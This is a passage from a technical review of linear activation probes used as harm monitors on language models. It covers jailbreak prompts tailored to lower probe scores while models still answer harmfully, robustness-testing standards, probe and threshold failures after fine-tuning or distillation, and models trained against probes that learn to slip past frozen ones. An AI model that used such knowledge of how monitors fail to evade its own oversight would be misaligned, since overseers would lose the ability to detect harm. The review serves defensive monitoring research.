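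The probe on Llama appears more robust, but the attack was weaker there. Without any safeguard, tailored prompts produced harmful answers for only about 15 of the 100 requests. A stronger attack might have lowered the probe's 49% block rate.

The external classifier's lead is also less secure than it appears in the table. A second kind of attack, with about a thirtieth of the search budget, produced harmful answers in 19% of attempts against the external classifier on Vicuna, compared with 3% for the first attack. The comparison also isn't purely between activations and text, because the classifier checked both requests and answers, while the probe checked only requests.

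### The claim that probes resist attack better

These results appear to contradict *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, which reports that activation monitors are more robust than text classifiers "across all levels of access". Its abstract does not define those levels or name the attacks, so the claim could cover anything from a few text-only attacks to optimisation against the probe's weights. The two would support very different conclusions. The claim is also comparative. A probe that misses 60% of attacks is more robust than a classifier that misses 80%, but neither would be a good safeguard.

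A plausible argument supports the claim. A small text classifier may not understand a disguised request that the larger monitored model understands. The probe reads the larger model's activations, and that model has to understand the request to answer it, so a disguise that hides the request from the probe might also prevent the model from answering.

However, the model can retain the information it needs to answer without retaining it along the one direction that a linear probe measures. On Vicuna, tailored prompts lowered the probe's scores to the range of harmless prompts while the model still gave harmful answers.

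Evidence from fixed attacks partly supports the workshop paper. Google DeepMind's selected probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than the prompted Gemini models, and Anthropic's probe nearly matched a much larger external classifier. The results on the rewritten requests and on Alotaibi and Ahmed's tailored prompts count against probes. The ranking therefore depends on the particular probe, classifier and attack, and the evidence does not show that one kind of monitor is more robust in general.

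The workshop paper also reports that probes and text classifiers make different errors, which agrees with Anthropic's results from combining the two.

### What a credible robustness test must include

A robustness report should describe what the attackers knew, what they could observe, how many attempts they made and how long they worked. Testers should give them at least as much access as real attackers will have. For a closed service, that means letting them make repeated attempts against the complete system. If the developer publishes both the model and the probe, the attackers should have full access to both.

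Testers should also run the same attacks without the monitor, because a monitor can block most harmful requests and still prevent little harm. Without a probe, Vicuna gave harmful answers to only 7% of plain harmful requests. The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of these requests but reduced the share that got harmful answers only to 3%. For each attack, testers should report the share of harmful answers with and without the monitor, as well as the share of prompts flagged.

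A test of a probe needs several kinds of attack, including some that differ from everything in the probe's training data, and a separate result for each. The filter for improbable text blocked every prompt containing the reused attack and none of the other prompts, so a tester could make it look perfect or useless through the choice of attack.

Deciding which answers are harmful also introduces error. Alotaibi and Ahmed had a language model grade the same answers more than once, and its verdict changed in 4.7% of repeated pairs. It also declined to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly ones where the attack had worked. Counting those as harmless would have lowered the measured attack success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards. A person should check a sample, including answers that were difficult to grade.

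The amount of useful detail in an answer also matters, because disguising a request can make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. If a test recorded only whether the model refused, these attacks would look equally dangerous.

The tester should attack the probe alone, to learn what it contributes, and then attack the assembled system, because results for separate parts can't simply be combined. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, 47% of requests were expected to get past all six safeguards, based on records of which requests got past each one separately. When the researchers attacked the complete system, 57% got through.

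Tests that use automated attacks also need several independent runs. On the unprotected Vicuna model, two runs of the same attack often succeeded on different requests, with a correlation of only about 0.62. On Llama, the first two runs seemed to support a clear conclusion about the safeguards, but it no longer held after the researchers added a third.

Every robustness figure should come with false positive rates at the same threshold, since an operator can stop more attacks by flagging more prompts of every kind. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks less weight, false alarms fell, but the selected probe's miss rate rose from 2.41% to 7.67% on the known jailbreaks and from 42.46% to 69.61% on the rewritten requests. The harmless prompts used to measure false positives must include difficult ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe to flag 1% of general instructions,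 but 26% of harmless prompts on sensitive topics went unanswered with the probe in place, compared with 8% without it.

Finally, the report should give the number of successful attacks and a confidence range. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds, a tester would need about three million independent attempts without a success, all by attackers at least as capable as those the service will face.

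## What happens when the model is trained further

A probe can also stop working without any attacker. Its weights and threshold fit the activations of one version of a model, but developers keep compressing, fine-tuning and replacing their models. After such a change, they can keep the probe's old weights (a frozen probe) or fit new ones to the changed model's activations (a refitted probe). How well a frozen probe works after further training depends largely on whether that training used the probe's score as an objective, which ordinary retraining does not.

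### Carrying a probe over to a successor

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each. One was the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples curated with its larger R1 model. Tsatsos also measured how far the training of each successor had turned the safety direction, which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

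| Base model | Successor | Turn | Change in AUROC, XSTest | Change in AUROC, OR-Bench | Frozen probe on successor, XSTest | Refitted probe, XSTest |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | −0.010 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | −0.006 | +0.016 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | +0.042 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | +0.017 | +0.024 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
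| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | +0.011 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | +0.027 | +0.053 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | −0.015 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | +0.006 | +0.011 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, which the probes had not been trained on. The size of the turn did not predict the change in AUROC. A probe trained on the successor beat the frozen probe by 0.006 to 0.033 on XSTest, so refitting would still have helped a little.

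The turn caused by distillation does not seem to be specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and most of them turned by similar amounts. The direction for prompt length turned further than the safety direction in all four families.

These results cover one distillation recipe and two families of base model. Tsatsos also fed every model raw text, whereas a deployed chat model receives text in its chat format. On XSTest, the uncertainty range for one distilled model includes a drop of up to 0.045.

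In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) had earlier trained probes on base models to predict answers that chat models refuse to give, such as an estimate of a country's average IQ. On many questions, these probes predicted the chat model's jailbroken answers about as well as probes trained on the chat model itself, but they often did worse on questions about political figures and invented names.

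### How a boundary survives a rotation

A two-dimensional example shows why a large turn can do little damage. Harmless prompts form a cloud centred at (0, 0) and harmful prompts form one centred at (2, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe's boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, so its score depends only on how far to the right a prompt lies. The probe's AUROC is 0.92.

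Suppose further training turns the line between the two centres by 30°, which moves the harmful cloud up and to the left, to (1.73, 1). The old boundary still runs between the clouds, but the horizontal gap between their centres shrinks from 2 to 1.73 (2 × cos 30°), and the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.89. Refitting the probe would tilt the boundary by 30° and restore the original AUROC.

If the harmful cloud instead moves straight up, to (2, 1.15), the line between the centres also turns by 30°. But the horizontal gap is still 2 and the AUROC is still 0.92, because the cloud has moved parallel to the boundary.

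Tsatsos compared the real probes with the first case. If rotation were the only cause of loss and the clouds were round, a frozen probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation that a refitted probe achieves, where θ is the angle of the turn. For the distilled models, that share would be 82–86%, but the frozen probes actually kept 88–98%, which suggests that part of the turn ran parallel to their boundaries. The instruction-tuned models showed no consistent pattern, so this explanation is tentative.

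### When fine-tuning does break a probe

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found many more failures in a larger test. It froze linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and then changed the models in up to twelve ways. The four probe tasks were detecting harmfulness, high stakes, private information, and the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8–3.3% of cases, depending on the method. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights, lowered it by that much in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the model was also quantised.

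Across all the updates, 36% of harmfulness probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC. The median AUROC of all harmfulness probes fell by only 0.024, but their median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. In a smaller check, probes that read the model's answers lost 0.082 AUROC on average, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

The choice of layer can't fully explain why Duan's probes failed so much more often than Tsatsos's, because even at the worst layer in Tsatsos's sweep, a simple mean-difference probe lost only 0.03. The task matters, since Duan's own XSTest probes had a large drop in just 8% of cases. However, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that XSTest probes on Qwen2.5-7B lost 8.1 points after the model was fine-tuned on 256 refusal examples.

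Another possible reason is that the probes read different tokens. Duan read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, while Tsatsos averaged activations over eight tokens of raw text, with no formatting tokens after the request. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the position Duan used reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so training a model to refuse differently could change them substantially. Consistent with this, Duan's harmfulness probes degraded mainly after safety-related fine-tuning and lost only 0.017 after fine-tuning on privacy.

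In 42 cases that Duan checked, refitting the probe recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC lost after further training. The models therefore still represented the difference between harmful and harmless content, but along another direction.

Duan also tested realignment, which needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that maps new activations back to old ones. The frozen probe then scores Ax instead of the new activation x. Realignment repaired all 111 stale cases by a lenient standard, which counted a case as repaired if it recovered half the loss or its AUROC rose above 0.70. For harmfulness, realignment brought AUROC to between 0.954 and 0.958, slightly above the original 0.951.

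### When the ranking survives but the threshold does not

Further training can make a frozen probe's old threshold unusable without changing its AUROC. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags 1% of them. If an update raises all scores, harmful and harmless, by one standard deviation of the harmless scores, AUROC stays the same but the threshold now flags 9.2% of harmless prompts. If the update lowers all scores by the same amount, the threshold flags only 0.04% of harmless prompts, but the probe misses more harmful requests.

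Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found both kinds of failure in public models. They set thresholds at a 1% false positive rate, then applied the same probes to later versions. The two largest changes were both in Mistral-7B:

| Update | False positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model to chat model | 1.01% → 15.12% | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
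| Chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 1% → about 0.05% | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The second failure is the harder one for an operator to notice.

In the first group of tests, which mostly compared base models with their chat versions, the false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In the second group, which mostly compared successive chat models or training stages, the rate doubled in two of nine cases and fell by more than half in one. The groups also differed in data and prompt format, so this is only weak evidence that later updates are safer. AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 cases, and a check based on Duan's criteria would have missed every failure.

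Resetting the threshold takes little work. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and moved the threshold so that 1% of them scored above it. In the first group, this brought the average false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Realigning the probe with one common way of fitting the map still left the false positive rate at the old threshold off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case, so an operator who realigns a probe must also reset its threshold.

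Tsatsos's probes had the same problem on harder prompts. They flagged 38–68% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound alarming on the distilled models, up from 29–42% on the base models, while AUROC barely changed.

### Probes on models trained to read ciphers

Fine-tuning can also give a model an ability that its probe was not trained on. He and colleagues tested a probe on versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on ciphers. Its AUROC on enciphered requests was about 60% before the cipher training and up to 98.85% after it, compared with 99.90% on plain text.

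The probe was frozen, so the gain must come from the model's new ability to decode the requests. This is useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, because teaching the model a private code does not by itself get a customer past the probe. He and colleagues did not test fine-tuning done specifically to avoid detection.

### Training the model against the probe

Developers can also use a probe's score as a training objective, on the theory that a model with fewer harmful activations will give fewer harmful answers. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a September 2026 study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, tested this on two models that readily answer harmful requests: Mistral-7B, whose developer had not trained it to refuse, and a version of Llama-3-8B that the researchers had modified to stop refusing.

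They fitted the first probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails. At each training step, the model answered a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, a probe scored every token of the answers, and the researchers adjusted the model with LoRA to reduce

loss = (1/T) Σ_t max(0, 1 + z_t) + β × KL

The first term is the probe loss, averaged over T answer tokens. A token with a logit of 2 adds 3 to the sum, one with a logit of −0.5 adds 0.5, and one at −1 or below adds nothing. Training therefore pushes every token to the harmless side of the boundary, with a margin of 1.

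The second term penalises drift from the original model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. The researchers computed it on ordinary, harmless exchanges so that the model would keep its general abilities. The factor β sets the strength of the penalty.

The experiment compared three ways of handling the probe as the model was trained further. The frozen probe stayed the same throughout. The continuously updated probe was trained further after every step, on the same 1,500 answers but with the current model's activations. The third probe was discarded after every step and replaced with a new one fitted from scratch.

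If the probe is frozen, training can lower the probe loss without changing the model's answers. Suppose harmful answers have an average logit of +2 and harmless ones −2. If training shifts all activations so that every logit falls by 3, the averages become −1 and −5. The loss drops almost to zero, although the classes are as far apart as before. An updated probe would move its boundary to −3, halfway between the new averages, and the harmful answers would again incur a loss.

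With frozen probes, the scores of both harmful and harmless answers fell until the average harmful answer scored below the decision boundary, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Harmful behaviour fell sharply when the probes were updated, and the probes' directions rotated by up to about 90° as the activations changed.

A language model graded harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average on 40 requests. The last two columns give the AUROC of a new linear probe that the researchers fitted after training. They tried single linear probes and sets of 16 non-linear probes that flag a token if any one fires.

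| Probe used in training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | Fresh probe, Mistral | Fresh probe, Llama |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Linear, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Linear, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Linear, refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 16 non-linear, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
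| 16 non-linear, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 non-linear, refitted from scratch | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

All these versions kept at least 95% of the original model's average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. But at most 1% of their answers to harmful requests were explicit refusals. Some answers turned the request into something harmless, such as a recipe for a "bomb" of a dish, and others only appeared to comply. A large share of the answers, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text, so a lower harmfulness score here partly means that the model had stopped answering such requests coherently.

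The small falls in the fresh probes' AUROCs may be partly noise, because with 250 test answers per class the sampling error of each AUROC is about 0.016. Even the original models' figures are modest for a monitor. If scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.88 corresponds to catching about 25% of harmful answers at a 1% false positive rate. The main test also used answers from BeaverTails, not the trained models' own. It shows that the models still represented harm in text written by others, which is weaker evidence about harm in their own answers. In the recipe for the "bomb" dish, the fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so it may have been responding to the wording rather than to harm.

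The study also applied the method to honesty in the reasoning model Qwen3-14B. The share of answers under pressure that agreed with the model's stated beliefs rose from 47% to 63% with an updated linear probe, and to as much as 75% with a set of such probes. The answers stayed coherent, which suggests that the method does not necessarily disrupt the model's text.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

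Many AI safety researchers object to training a model against a probe, which critics call "the most forbidden technique", because they want to keep probes as an independent test. If a developer trains a model until a probe stops firing, the probe can no longer show whether the model has improved or still represents harmful content in a form the probe can't detect. The debate intensified in early 2026 over Goodfire, an interpretability company that used probe scores as a reward to reduce made-up claims.

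*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) defends research into training on model internals. Nanda, a co-author of Google DeepMind's paper on probes for Gemini, points out that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid training on activations. Some goals may also be easier to express through activations, such as the goal that a model should not behave well only because it knows it is being tested. And if one probe breaks, other methods of inspection may still work.

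A commenter on the post replies that developers tend to use a profitable method until somebody shows that it causes hiding, so making the method practical could lead to its use before anyone has tested for hiding. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* sides with the critics on straightforward use in language models but supports research into other forms.

Nanda expected that developers could probably replace a frozen probe after training a model against it. The September study supports this, as fresh probes worked well on models trained against frozen ones. He was more worried about probes that developers regularly retrain, because each new probe closes off another way of hiding and could eventually leave nothing for any probe to find. This did not happen in the study, at least within the 50 training steps that the researchers ran on the harmfulness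 task. The closest evidence for it was that some later layers became harder to read when the researchers refitted the probe from scratch at every step.

This is good evidence that training on a probe doesn't always destroy monitoring, but it doesn't establish that the practice is safe for the most capable models. The study covers three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two tasks, and linear or small non-linear probes, while Nanda is concerned about what much longer training would do. The researchers also calculated directly how to change the activations to lower the probe's score. Goodfire used reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers without that information. Nanda thinks reinforcement learning is less likely to break a probe for this reason, while a commenter expects it to teach evasion that works against more probes. The September study can't resolve that disagreement.

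### When to recalibrate and when to refit

Recalibrating means resetting the threshold, and refitting means training new weights. The evidence supports different rules for different changes:

| What changed | Threshold | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Check, and reset if the false positive rate has moved | Keep, after a spot check of recall |
| Chat format or system prompt | Reset | Keep if recall holds |
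| Fine-tuning, or a new version with the same architecture | Reset | Compare with a refitted probe |
| Architecture or activation width | Set from scratch | Fit a new probe |
| Training that used the probe's score | Set from scratch | Fit a new probe on data that the training did not use |

The operator needs about a thousand stored harmless prompts to reset a 1% threshold, and at least ten times as many to reset a 0.1% threshold. The prompts must resemble current traffic. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which resetting worked only when the prompts came from the same population as those used to validate the original threshold.

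The operator should then measure recall on stored harmful prompts at the new threshold. If recall has fallen by more than sampling error, the operator should retrain the probe. AUROC is a poor basis for this decision because recall fell far more than AUROC in Duan's harmfulness probes.

Refitting the probe is worth trying after any fine-tuning if the builder has kept the labelled text, because it takes only one pass through the new model and a quick fit. The builder should compare the old and new probes on a source that neither was trained on and deploy the better one. Realignment is useful mainly when the labelled examples are no longer available. For a probe that reads answers, the builder should also collect and label some new answers, because the updated model may write quite different ones.

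A developer who trains a model against one probe should keep other probes out of the training, preferably ones fitted on different data and at different layers. After training, the developer should use those probes to score the model's own answers and have people read a sample of the answers.
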